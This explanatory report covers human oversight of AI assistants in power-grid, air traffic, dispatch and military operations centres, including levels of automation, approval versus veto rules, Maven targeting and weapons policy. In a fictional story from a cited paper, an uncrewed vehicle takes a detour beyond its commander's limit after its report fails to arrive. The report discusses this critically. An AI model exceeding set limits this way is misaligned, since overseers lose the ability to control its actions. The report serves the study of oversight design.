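# Human oversight of AI assistants in operations centres: authority, warnings and the ability to interpret

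## What is an operations centre, and what does an AI assistant do there?

An operations centre is a staffed room from which people monitor and direct activity elsewhere in real time. Air traffic controllers work in one, as do the people who keep a power grid in balance, watch a company's computer network for intruders, send out ambulances or run a military campaign. These rooms are also called control rooms, watch floors, dispatch centres or command posts. In all of them, more information arrives than the people on shift can read, and some of it needs prompt attention.

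AI assistants are one response to that problem. They are software that uses machine learning or a language model to detect, rank, explain, recommend or draft for the person on shift. They need human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. According to the paper, intervening requires both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out.

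### How the rooms work

Most centres run day and night, so staff work in shifts and hand over to one another. Within a shift, they split the work. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical mid-sized control room for a power grid, with a lead operator, a second operator and a shift supervisor, and a wall-sized diagram of the network in view. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, lets a manager, a supervisor or a controller-in-charge supervise a watch. Its *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities* also bars administrative duties that interfere with operational ones. The FAA says the supervisor's tasks include setting goals for the shift, monitoring traffic flow, assigning people to positions and arranging their relief.

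Other centres divide the work differently. In emergency dispatch, one person may take the call while another sends the vehicle. In a network security centre, junior analysts commonly sort the alerts and pass the serious ones up. A military watch officer answers to a commander or the commander's delegate. Whatever their local titles, the operator is the person on shift who receives the assistant's outputs and acts within a set remit, and the supervisor is the person above them who can overrule, reassign or escalate.

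Operators work from many data feeds. According to Anderson and colleagues, even a small or mid-sized grid control room receives thousands of measurements from field equipment every few seconds, along with alarm logs, maps and charts. Much of the other information arrives by voice, because operators coordinate most of their actions with field crews and other control centres by telephone or radio. They have to combine all this into situational awareness, a working picture of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next.

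Deadlines in operations centres are short, and on the power grid they are written down. The transmission manual of PJM (2026), which operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states and Washington, DC, requires dispatchers to run the network so that it can survive the failure of any single piece of equipment (the n−1 rule). Dispatchers must therefore act before a failure happens. If one does happen, they have 30 minutes to return the network to a state that could survive another. Anderson and colleagues give a deadline of 15 minutes for limits whose breach could bring down a whole region.

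North America has about 180 transmission operators, the companies and agencies that run high-voltage lines. They must comply with the directives of 18 reliability coordinators, because only the coordinator can see the whole region, including trouble that one company is causing on a neighbour's lines. The person closest to the equipment therefore often lacks final authority over it, and this was true long before operations centres had AI assistants.

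### What the assistant can do

An assistant's possible jobs differ in reach, meaning how much of the path from signal to action the software covers.

1. Detect. The assistant picks out a pattern that may need attention, such as smoke on a hillside.
2. Rank. It puts the most urgent of several hundred warnings at the top of the list.
3. Explain. It sets out the measurements, documents or past events behind a warning.
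4. Recommend. It proposes a response.
5. Draft. It writes the report, message or order that a person will then send.
6. Carry out. It acts, with no person making the final move.

The first five leave the last step to a person but still influence it. An operator who has time for ten warnings will read the ten at the top, so whoever designs the ranking helps determine what happens.

Civilian centres have assistants at several of these levels. In September 2026 the FAA launched SMART, which combines roughly 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather (Ryan, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, 2026). By 11 November the agency had taken its AI system nationwide (Broderick, *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*, 2026). Controllers keep the final decision (WFTV, *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight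 routes*, 2026), though critics worry about safety and technical errors. Rose's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) puts the cost of the FAA's wider efficiency programme at $875 million and reports a different complaint, that it will not solve air traffic control's bigger problems.

The German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented GridCompanion in April 2026. VDE (2026), the German electrotechnical association, describes it as an assistant that helps control-room staff with their analyses, does not intervene in the grid, and runs entirely on the grid operator's own computers.

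Emergency dispatch has gone further towards the sixth job. CISA (2025), the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, reported that an AI assistant at a centre in Jefferson County, Colorado, was processing up to 40% of calls on the administrative line. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) describes how that city uses one on the emergency line itself, under narrow conditions. The city's centre handles more than a thousand emergency calls a day, and a single car crash can produce many of them. The AI answers only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, sends the caller back to the queue for a human. If the caller says yes, the AI says that the centre knows about the crash and that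 anyone who was involved or has more to report should stay on the line. The centre still logs and records the call.

Tyler raises the risk that speech recognition will fail on strong accents. The design handles most such failures by passing callers to a person when the software cannot recognise their answer as "yes". It gives less protection when a caller who saw something the first callers missed says yes and hangs up.

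### From fixed alarms to agents

The oldest warnings in operations centres need no AI. An engineer sets a limit, and an alarm sounds when a measurement crosses it. The software that checks a power grid for possible failures works in basically the same way. Every few minutes it simulates the loss of each line, transformer and large generator in turn, which comes to more than 9,000 cases for the western grid of North America. According to Anderson and colleagues, the software labels a failure "potentially harmful" if it would load some equipment to 95% of its rating, and "harmful" above 100%. An operator can therefore see why an alarm went off by checking one number.

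Trained classifiers came next. These programs learn the boundary between normal and abnormal from past examples, often across many measurements at once, instead of using a limit set by a person. Researchers have proposed AI for checking grid failures since the 1970s, first with hand-built decision rules and later with neural networks. Yet in August 2024 Anderson and colleagues judged that few, if any, such tools had reached utility control rooms. They blamed the grid's changing layout. Lines go in and out of service all the time, and a program trained on one layout may be wrong about another.

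Language models were brought in for a different task, handling paperwork. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan described a pilot at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid. The assistant was meant to help staff check new requests to take equipment out of service by spotting anomalies, extracting the facts that matter to operators and recommending next steps. To reduce invented answers, it retrieves relevant past requests and procedures, then answers from them with references. Its suggestions were to remain advisory.

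Khuhro reported from a 2026 conference panel, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, that this system is now in production. It has become a set of agents, which are programs that use a language model to pursue a goal over several steps. Each night, one agent reviews more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flags anomalies. Another answers questions about procedures, with citations. A third watches critical outages continuously and raises an alert when conditions change. The human reviewers, whose teams had been spending about 40 hours on each day's outages, keep the final authority.

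Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, the company that supplies the system, and the results he reports are about speed. He doesn't say how many flags were wrong or how many problems the agents missed. Most of the work also happens the night before, when a reviewer has time to check it, and only the monitoring agent works under the time pressure of a control-room alarm.

None of these grid operators is proposing to give AI control of the grid. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026) listed uses for AI at PJM, including outage planning, forecasting and operator training, but ruled out autonomous operation and wrote that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever".

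### A warning at 14:02

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. The people, the lines and the numbers in it are all made up.

Two high-voltage lines, A and B, carry power from generating plants in the north to a city in the south. It is a hot afternoon and demand is climbing. At 14:02 the control room's AI assistant warns that Line A will overload within 20 minutes if Line B fails, and recommends moving 200 megawatts of generation.

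The "if" means that nothing has broken yet. When one of two parallel lines fails, its power shifts at once to the other. Anderson and colleagues work through a case on a simulated grid where two lines each carry 70% of their limit. An operator adding these mentally would expect the remaining line to carry 140% of its limit after the other fails, and the full simulation gives 134.8%. Protective equipment would then disconnect that line too, its load would move to other lines, and a regional blackout could follow.

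In the invented case, the ordinary failure check at 14:00 showed that losing Line B would load Line A to 96% of its limit, which is high but permitted. The assistant adds a demand forecast to this check and calculates that by 14:22 the same failure would push Line A past 100%. Moving 200 megawatts of generation, about the average demand of 160,000 American homes, means reducing output from plants in the north by that amount and increasing output from plants near the city by the same amount. Total supply stays the same, but less power has to cross the two lines.

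The warning depends on readings from meters in substations, which report flows and voltages. Software reconciles these readings into one consistent picture of the grid. If a meter has failed, or the software shows a switch as closed when it is open, the forecast and the recommendation will be based on that mistake. Before judging the advice, the operator therefore needs a way to see which measurements it uses and whether they are up to date.

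The operator acknowledges the warning, which shows only that a named person has seen it. The operator then checks whether Line A's present load looks right and whether the forecast fits the weather. Operators normally try free remedies first, such as switching lines or adjusting voltage equipment, then move generation, which costs money, and cut off customers only in an emergency. The assistant has skipped the free remedies and recommended moving generation. That may be correct, but the operator should know why. The operator also has to test the move against other possible failures, because relieving Line A could overload another line.

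The operator needs authorisation to act. In the workflow that Anderson and colleagues describe, operators submit proposed actions to the reliability coordinator for approval. In this example, the operator takes the plan to the shift supervisor, who can approve it, overrule it or pass it up to the coordinator. Doing nothing is also a decision, because if nobody has acted by 14:22, the grid will be in a state that PJM's dispatchers would have to correct within 30 minutes under their manual, whether or not Line B fails.

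Throughout, the operator logs the warning, the decision and the reason. This log matters more than usual in a case like this one. If the supervisor approves, the generation is shifted and Line B stays in service all afternoon, the utility has spent money with no visible result. Without the log, nobody could later tell whether the precaution was worthwhile.

### In the loop, on the loop

With a human in the loop, the assistant acts only after a person approves, so the 200 megawatts stay where they are while the supervisor thinks. With a human on the loop, it proceeds unless a person stops it, and might start moving generation at 14:07 if nobody intervened. If the supervisor is on the telephone and misses the message, the first arrangement leaves the grid exposed, while the second lets the assistant change it without anyone having agreed.

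Some real arrangements fit neither description well. Power grids have long used remedial action schemes, which are equipment preset to act by itself when a particular failure occurs. PJM's dispatchers decide in advance whether a scheme should be on or off, direct its owner to switch it, and log the change. They don't rely on a scheme in live operation until it has gone through PJM's committees and been added to its manual. People exercise their authority beforehand because a failure leaves no time to do so. In New Orleans, no dispatcher approves the AI's exchange with a caller or is free to interrupt it. The safeguards are the narrow conditions of use and the caller's own answer. In military centres, software such as the US Maven Smart System helps staff find and select targets, so the choice between these arrangements can determine who is killed.

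A person in either position can show automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. An operator who moves the 200 megawatts on advice based on a broken meter makes the first mistake. The second is harder to notice because the assistant gives no warning and the operator never looks at Line A.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting correct advice because it comes from a machine when the same advice from a colleague would have been convincing. Anderson and colleagues describe grid operators as sceptical of new technology and likely to reject tools that do not match how they reason, though they concede that the evidence is mainly anecdotal. Such scepticism need not be aversion. An operator who rejects the 14:02 recommendation after finding a stale measurement has done the job properly, but a log that records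 only "rejected" would not distinguish that operator from one who wrongly rejected it unread.

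## Who holds the authority to decide, and how can it be shared with a machine?

The operator at 14:02 could reject the assistant's advice because the assistant had not acted on it. The same software could have listed several moves and let the operator pick one, or it could have sent the order to the power plants itself. Whoever configures the assistant chooses how much of the decision to leave to the operator, usually long before the shift begins.

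### Ten levels of automation

In 1978, MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people at the surface could share control with an underwater robot. They ranked the ways to divide the work in ten levels, and researchers still use their scale. The table below gives the simplified form that later became standard and applies each level to the invented grid case, in which moving 200 megawatts of generation would protect Line A.

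| Level | What the computer does | In the grid case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing. The person decides and acts. | The operator reads the 14:00 failure check and works out what to do. |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every move that would relieve Line A. |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best three. |
| 4 | Suggests one | The assistant recommends moving 200 megawatts. |
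| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The operator presses "approve" and the orders go to the plants. |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The move starts at 14:07 unless someone stops it. |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The move starts at 14:02 and a message reports it. |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | An operator who notices that the flows have changed has to ask why. |
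| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | A message appears only if the software's own rules rate the move as important. |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The operator gets no message and has no means of reversing the move. |

The invented assistant works at level 4. Its operator sees only one option, so the free remedies that the assistant skipped, such as switching lines, don't appear on the screen. At level 2 they would appear, but the operator might spend five of the 20 available minutes reading the list.

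Moving from level 4 to level 5 removes a chance to catch mistakes, although a person still approves the action. At level 4 the operator also has to telephone the plants or enter the new output figures, and may notice a mistake while doing so, whereas at level 5 the operator only has to press once. From level 7 upwards the person decides nothing beforehand, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards.

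### A separate level for each stage

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. It does so because a single level of automation cannot describe an assistant that does some parts of a job alone and leaves others to people. A designer can set a different level for each stage.

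In the grid case, meters and software gather the readings with almost no human help, and software does nearly all the analysis, from the failure check to the demand forecast. The assistant then suggests one move for a person to accept or refuse, and people carry out any move that is accepted. The supplier could fairly call this assistant "advisory", even though its advice rests on gathering and analysis that are almost fully automated and that an operator with 20 minutes cannot redo by hand.

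Parasuraman and his co-authors advised designers to consider first how a given level of automation would affect the operator's workload, awareness of the situation and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. They were more willing to accept high levels of automation for gathering and analysing information than for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences. This advice holds only while the gathering and analysis are reliable. If a forecast uses data from a dead meter, the operator still has full control of the decision but has only wrong options to choose from.

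### Approval or veto

At level 5, the human is in the loop and must approve an action before the machine takes it. At level 6, the human is on the loop and can veto the action, but the machine goes ahead if nobody answers.

A simple calculation can help in choosing between an approval rule, under which the assistant's advice is carried out only if a person agrees, and a veto rule, under which it is carried out unless a person objects. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is right, *M* the average harm from not acting on right advice, and *W* the average harm from acting on wrong advice. When nobody answers, the expected harm is *p* × *M* under the approval rule and (1 − *p*) × *W* under the veto rule. If the advice is right nine times in ten, the veto rule does less harm on average as long as *W* is less than nine times *M*.

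A veto has a fair case on the grid. Moving generation needlessly costs money and might load another line, while failing to move it when needed leaves the network one failure away from serious trouble. For a military strike, *W* includes the deaths of people who should never have been targets, and *M* is often a delay. Few people would accept a nine-to-one limit there, so approval is the natural rule.

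The weak point in this calculation is *p*. Operators tend to go silent when they are overloaded. On a power grid, that happens in storms and after several failures at once, when the network looks least like the past examples the assistant learned from. *p* should therefore be the assistant's accuracy in those hours, which may be well below its yearly average.

Both rules also depend on how long a proper check takes. If the plants can change their output by 20 megawatts a minute, moving 200 megawatts takes ten minutes and must start by 14:12 to finish by 14:22. If the operator needs eight minutes to check the readings, test the move against other failures and reach the supervisor, approval can come at 14:10, just in time. A veto window that closes at 14:07 is too short, because the move starts while the operator is still checking. The operator could stop the move at 14:10 and return the plants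 to their earlier output, but 60 megawatts would already have shifted. Starting before the check is finished is tolerable only for actions that people can undo.

### Air traffic control: who may switch it off?

Gaube and colleagues apply their oversight framework to air traffic control as a trial. The tools in their example predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecast each aircraft's path, detect possible collisions and recommend ways to avoid them. The software can make these predictions on its own, so controllers don't have to simulate flight paths in their heads. Controllers keep the authority to tell pilots what to do, and they can do more than accept or reject the software's recommendations.

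If the software finds that two aircraft will pass too close together and recommends turning one of them, the controller can accept the turn, adjust it, or ignore it and give a different instruction. The controller can also check first with the pilot, a supervisor or ground staff. If the recommendations look dangerous, staff can temporarily disable that function and return to manual procedures. They can escalate the fault to technicians on call or log it for later study. Gaube and colleagues treat each decision to accept or override a recommendation as an act of oversight, so they see oversight as part of ordinary controlling rather than a separate inspection.

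An override affects the aircraft in one sector, but disabling a shared tool can affect every controller who relies on it. The paper is inconsistent about who may disable one. Its description of the staff gives both controllers and supervisors the authority to disable malfunctioning systems, while its description of how they decide leaves switching systems on and off to supervisors. The paper also lists unclear responsibility between controller and supervisor as a way for oversight to fail, so a working centre would need to settle the point in its procedures. One sensible rule would let controllers stop using a function in their own sector at once, but let only the supervisor switch it off for the whole room.

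People outside the operations room also hold authority over the tools. Safety engineers trace the causes of faults that controllers report, developers retrain the models, and compliance staff can suspend a system.

Anyone who switches a system off needs a backup. The paper notes that many air traffic organisations keep basic backup systems with just enough function to land every aircraft safely. Without one, a supervisor might have the right to switch off the assistant but be unable to do so safely. The example is a template that researchers filled in, so it shows how a centre could set out authority but is not evidence of how controllers use that authority in practice.

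### Maven: who validates, what the software ranks, who orders the strike

In the US military's Maven Smart System, people and software share a more serious decision. The system came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, starting with the analysis of drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, has been the main contractor since.

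Maven's interface puts intelligence from many sources on a single map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts review and validate the label.

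A user can then select a target. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other forces that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same interface. In the terms of the 2000 model, software does most of the information gathering and the first round of analysis. People choose the target, choose what will strike it from the software's ranked list, and give the command.

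The role of language models in this is less clear. CSIS cites a former Maven technology chief, Sean Batir, who said the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, find patterns across thousands of detections and develop courses of action. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes a smaller role for Claude, Anthropic's model. In that account, Claude helps coordinate the other modules and makes the system easier to operate, but does not recommend targets directly. Both accounts can be true, since a model that summarises options for a planner can influence the choice without naming a target.

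CSIS drew partly on public demonstrations and Palantir's own documents, which show what the interface lets a user do. Who has the right to do it is a separate matter, and depends on the military process around the software. Defense One describes that process in six steps, following the journalist Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*:

1. A commander asks for targeting options.
2. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places that forces must not strike, such as schools.
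3. A weapons specialist matches targets with available munitions.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. The operations staff turn the plan into orders for units.

Defense One also reports that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target. In principle, then, several people handle a target before anyone fires at it, and any of them might notice a mistake.

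Maven shortens the path between these people. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work used to take eight or nine systems, with staff moving detections from one to another by hand. CSIS also quotes an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. Much of the additional staff's work was probably drudgery, but they might also have looked at a target and objected.

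### When a right to refuse is real

Formal authority is the right to make a decision, given to a person by rules or orders. Effective authority is the person's real ability to decide otherwise, given the time, information and pressure at that moment. Maven's analysts have formal authority over its labels because their job is to review them, but it is harder to establish how much effective authority they have.

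In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, cited in Kraus (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, an officer describes agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid rhythm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This could be good practice, since an expert may need only a second to confirm each tank in an open field, or it could mean the officer had stopped looking. To tell which, one would need to know how many labels the officer rejected, how long the officer spent on each, and how many accepted labels later proved wrong. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were incorrect in its early use in Somalia, so an officer who accepted all of them would have been wrong more often than right. The models have improved since then.

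CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of analytical rigour. Defense One concludes from the missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that targets moved through the process faster than people could verify them. Neither reports how long people spent on each target, which would be the most direct evidence.

Operators need time to exercise their authority. If an assistant sends an operator 60 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, the operator can check only 20 of them. The operator still has formal authority over the other 40 but almost no effective authority, however good the training or the screen. The centre can employ more people, reduce the number of recommendations, or decide openly which kinds will go through without a check.

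Time is only one requirement. According to Gaube and colleagues, people who are to intervene need permission, skill, a correct picture of the situation, willingness to take a risk, and coordination with others who share the task. Intervening must also be feasible, which depends on how much effort and cost it involves and how often it is needed. At 14:02 the operator may have the right to refuse the recommendation but no way to see which meters fed the forecast. Or the software may require a page of written reasons to refuse but only one click to accept. A manager could fix both design faults without changing anyone's formal authority.

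The paper warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. An organisation may find this convenient, because there is always a person to blame, but it does little to protect the people whom the system's errors would hurt.

### Control or command?

If people cannot check every action a machine takes, an organisation can restrict the machine until they can, or it can have people set the purpose and limits beforehand and let the machine act within them. In the debate over military robots, the first policy is called meaningful human control and the second is called meaningful human command.

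Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. They draw four conditions for control from earlier definitions. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a way to change or stop what the system is doing, and enough time to use it. The system has to be predictable and well tested. An accountability framework has to cover the system from design to retirement.

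Hepworth and colleagues prefer command, drawing on mission command, a doctrine in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, but let them decide how. The commander of a machine would state an intent, priorities and limits. The machine would choose actions inside those limits and report when it needed to go outside them. Responsibility would run up the chain of command, as it does for a human unit. They credit the term to Devitt, who in 2023 compared such instructions to the directives that patients leave for their doctors in case they can no longer speak for themselves.

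Hepworth and colleagues' most serious objection to control is that it may be missing when people need it most. It depends on a working link, which an enemy can jam, and on a person keeping up, which means losing the speed that was the reason for using the machine. They find it paradoxical to build an autonomous system and then hold it back so that a human can supervise each step.

This argument is strong for a vehicle on a battlefield but weaker in an operations centre, where the operator and the assistant usually share a screen and the assistant gives advice. Only the point about speed still applies, and its strength depends on whether the deadline is real. A dispatcher at PJM has 30 minutes after a failure because the grid may not survive another one. A targeting cell working through a list of fixed buildings may have no such reason to hurry.

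The best argument against command comes from a fictional story in the same paper. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The commander orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The message arrives when the vehicle is partway round, and the commander approves the detour.

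Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should. Yet the commander's limit held only while there was radio contact. By the time the commander approved the detour, the vehicle was already well into it and the commander had little choice. The story doesn't show what would have happened if the commander had thought the detour too dangerous.

A commander relies on a human driver because of shared training, a shared culture and mutual trust, and the paper accepts that mutual trust does not carry over to machines. This weakens a possible defence of command, that a human driver out of contact would have acted as the machine did and earned praise for it. The paper also treats verifying that a machine works under the same norms as a soldier as an unsolved problem, and one of its examples shows how easily people could misjudge this. A supply vehicle keeps following the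 platoon sergeant because of a quirk in the scoring rule that shaped its behaviour, but the soldiers may take this for loyalty.

A commander could meet part of the objection by adding "if you cannot reach me, stop" or "if you cannot reach me, use your judgement" to the order. The order in the story included neither. PJM's remedial action schemes avoid the problem by using preset actions, which leave no intent to interpret. The more freedom an assistant has, the more the commander must settle beforehand about lost contact, conflicting aims and bad data. Control remains feasible for an assistant that only advises, and there is little reason to give it up. Command becomes a realistic option when software begins to carry out several steps on its own.

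According to Hepworth and colleagues, the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". International negotiators have not settled on either phrase.

### What the American rule for weapons requires

The main US policy on the subject is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Hepworth and colleagues (2026) treat the revision as the source of the most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

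The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not fix that level or require a person to approve each shot, but it does require realistic testing, training, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand. Senior officials must also review and approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins, and again before forces use them. The directive can therefore permit a weapon that selects its own targets, which makes it looser than the rule Defense One reports, under which humans select every target.

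It is unclear how far the directive applies to Maven. A user orders the strike, so the software falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those that find possible targets, alert an operator to them and rank them by priority, while leaving the choice of target to the operator. That fairly describes Maven. But the category is for weapon systems, and the Pentagon could say that Maven is a planning tool and the missile is the weapon.

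General Chris Donahue commanded the army corps that used Maven to help Ukraine in 2022. Kraus reports that when Manson asked him whether Maven was a weapons system, he agreed wholeheartedly. He expected that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". Even if the Pentagon adopted his view, the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, so software that influences thousands of strikes could receive less scrutiny than a single type of drone that fires on its own.

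The gap arises because the definition depends on the last step. If a person comes between the software's choice and the shot, the system does not count as autonomous, however little that person knows or could change. Even an analyst who says "accept" all day meets this condition. The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act do not close the gap either, because the Act exempts military systems.

Suppliers have tried to set their own limits by contract. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. In 2026, according to CSIS, the Pentagon demanded wording that would allow "any lawful use", and the company refused. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic went to court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google reached agreements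 to provide their technology on classified networks. A supplier's terms are evidently an unreliable way to divide authority when the customer can turn to a competitor. The weapons term, like the directive's definition, concerned full autonomy, so it might not have restricted a workflow in which a user gives the final order.

### What the United States and China said in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He used the term "SI", short for super intelligence. The White House had said after a September summit that the two leaders agreed to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree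 to set up AI safety channel*).

Bessent described the agreement in three ways that promise different things. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and in the same sentence that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first and broadest version would cover every strike that Maven supports, while a president could satisfy the last and narrowest by ordering a campaign and leaving the choice of each target to software.

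Bessent gave his account in a television interview. China published a written account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), in which Xi says that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's own remark, not as a joint commitment, and does not mention military decisions. The phrase had already appeared in the headline of Stan's (2026) article about the September talks, *‘Always under human control’*. A week after Bessent's interview, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

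An earlier agreement was narrower and firmer. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported a written White House statement from November 2024 that Presidents Biden and Xi had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording specifies the decision and places control over it with humans, whereas Bessent's leaves open which military decisions count and what a person must do to be "involved". On the ten-level scale, a person who approves a single suggestion and a person who has 30 seconds to veto it are both involved.

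The two governments may also mean different things by autonomy. According to Breaking Defense, China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off once it is running. A system that chose and attacked targets by itself but had an off switch would not be autonomous under that definition, so a promise to avoid autonomous weapons would not cover it.

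## What should happen when the operator and the machine disagree?

A priority rule sets in advance whose instruction people must follow when a human and the software reach different conclusions. Keeping a human involved in the decision doesn't settle this by itself. The two simplest rules are to always follow the human and to trust the machine. The four events below include counterexamples to both.

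| Event | What the machine indicated | What people did | Time to decide | Who was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen, 2002 | The airliner should climb | Its crew descended, as a controller had instructed | 36 seconds | The machine |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An approaching aircraft was climbing | The crew reported it descending and the captain fired | Under 4 minutes | The machine |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | Two friendly aircraft were missiles | One crew fired; another battery fired automatically after an ambiguous order | About a minute or less in the first case | Neither |
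| Soviet warning centre, 1983 | Five American missiles were on their way | The duty officer reported a false alarm | About 5 minutes | The person |

### Überlingen: one crew, two instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed near the town of Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each plane also carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which detects other aircraft by radio without help from the ground. TCAS first warns of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two planes' devices coordinate, so that one crew receives an advisory to climb and the other an advisory to descend.

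*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the official German inquiry by the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders. At 21:34:42 both crews received the traffic warning. Seven seconds later the controller, who had noticed the conflict too late, began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend. At 21:34:56, just as the pilot pushed the nose down, TCAS issued "climb, climb". The Boeing's crew received "descend, descend" at the same moment and obeyed. A copilot in the Tupolev pointed out the instruction to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction at 21:35:03. The planes collided at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people on board.

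The controller gave both instructions without knowing that they contradicted TCAS. The Boeing's crew reported their "TCAS descent" only 13 seconds before the collision. The controller was also working alone, because his employer had for years let one of the two night controllers rest when traffic was light. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilots' site Code7700, adds that he did not know that warning systems on the ground were offline.

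The rules didn't make clear who could overrule whom. The BFU found the international regulations and the operating manuals incomplete and partly contradictory. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, one guide for pilots called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control. A crew could reasonably have taken this to mean that the controller came first. Pilots trained in the United States already put TCAS first.

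In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, decided that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. MiGFlug reports that the BFU had recommended this, and that Japan had asked for the same change after two of its airliners nearly collided in 2001. A pilots' forum thread, *Investigation Report May 2004*, quotes the BFU's reasoning that the crew must comply at once and tell the controller afterwards, because checking first could use up the time needed to avoid the collision. The BFU also reasoned that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply.

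The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS, as the later rule requires, and died because the Tupolev's crew did not follow theirs. If the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev's descent might have been enough to separate the planes. When two parties have to coordinate, following the same rule can matter more than which source the rule favours.

The new rule covers only one kind of instruction, given in the last seconds before a possible collision by a device that detects the other aircraft directly. Controllers still direct the traffic at all other times.

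### USS Vincennes: correct data that nobody used

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later, the ship shot the plane down, killing some 290 people.

The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the plane from take-off. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the recorded data were correct. They showed a steady climb and a transponder code in the mode that civilian aircraft use, although military aircraft can use it too. But the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them and speeding up.

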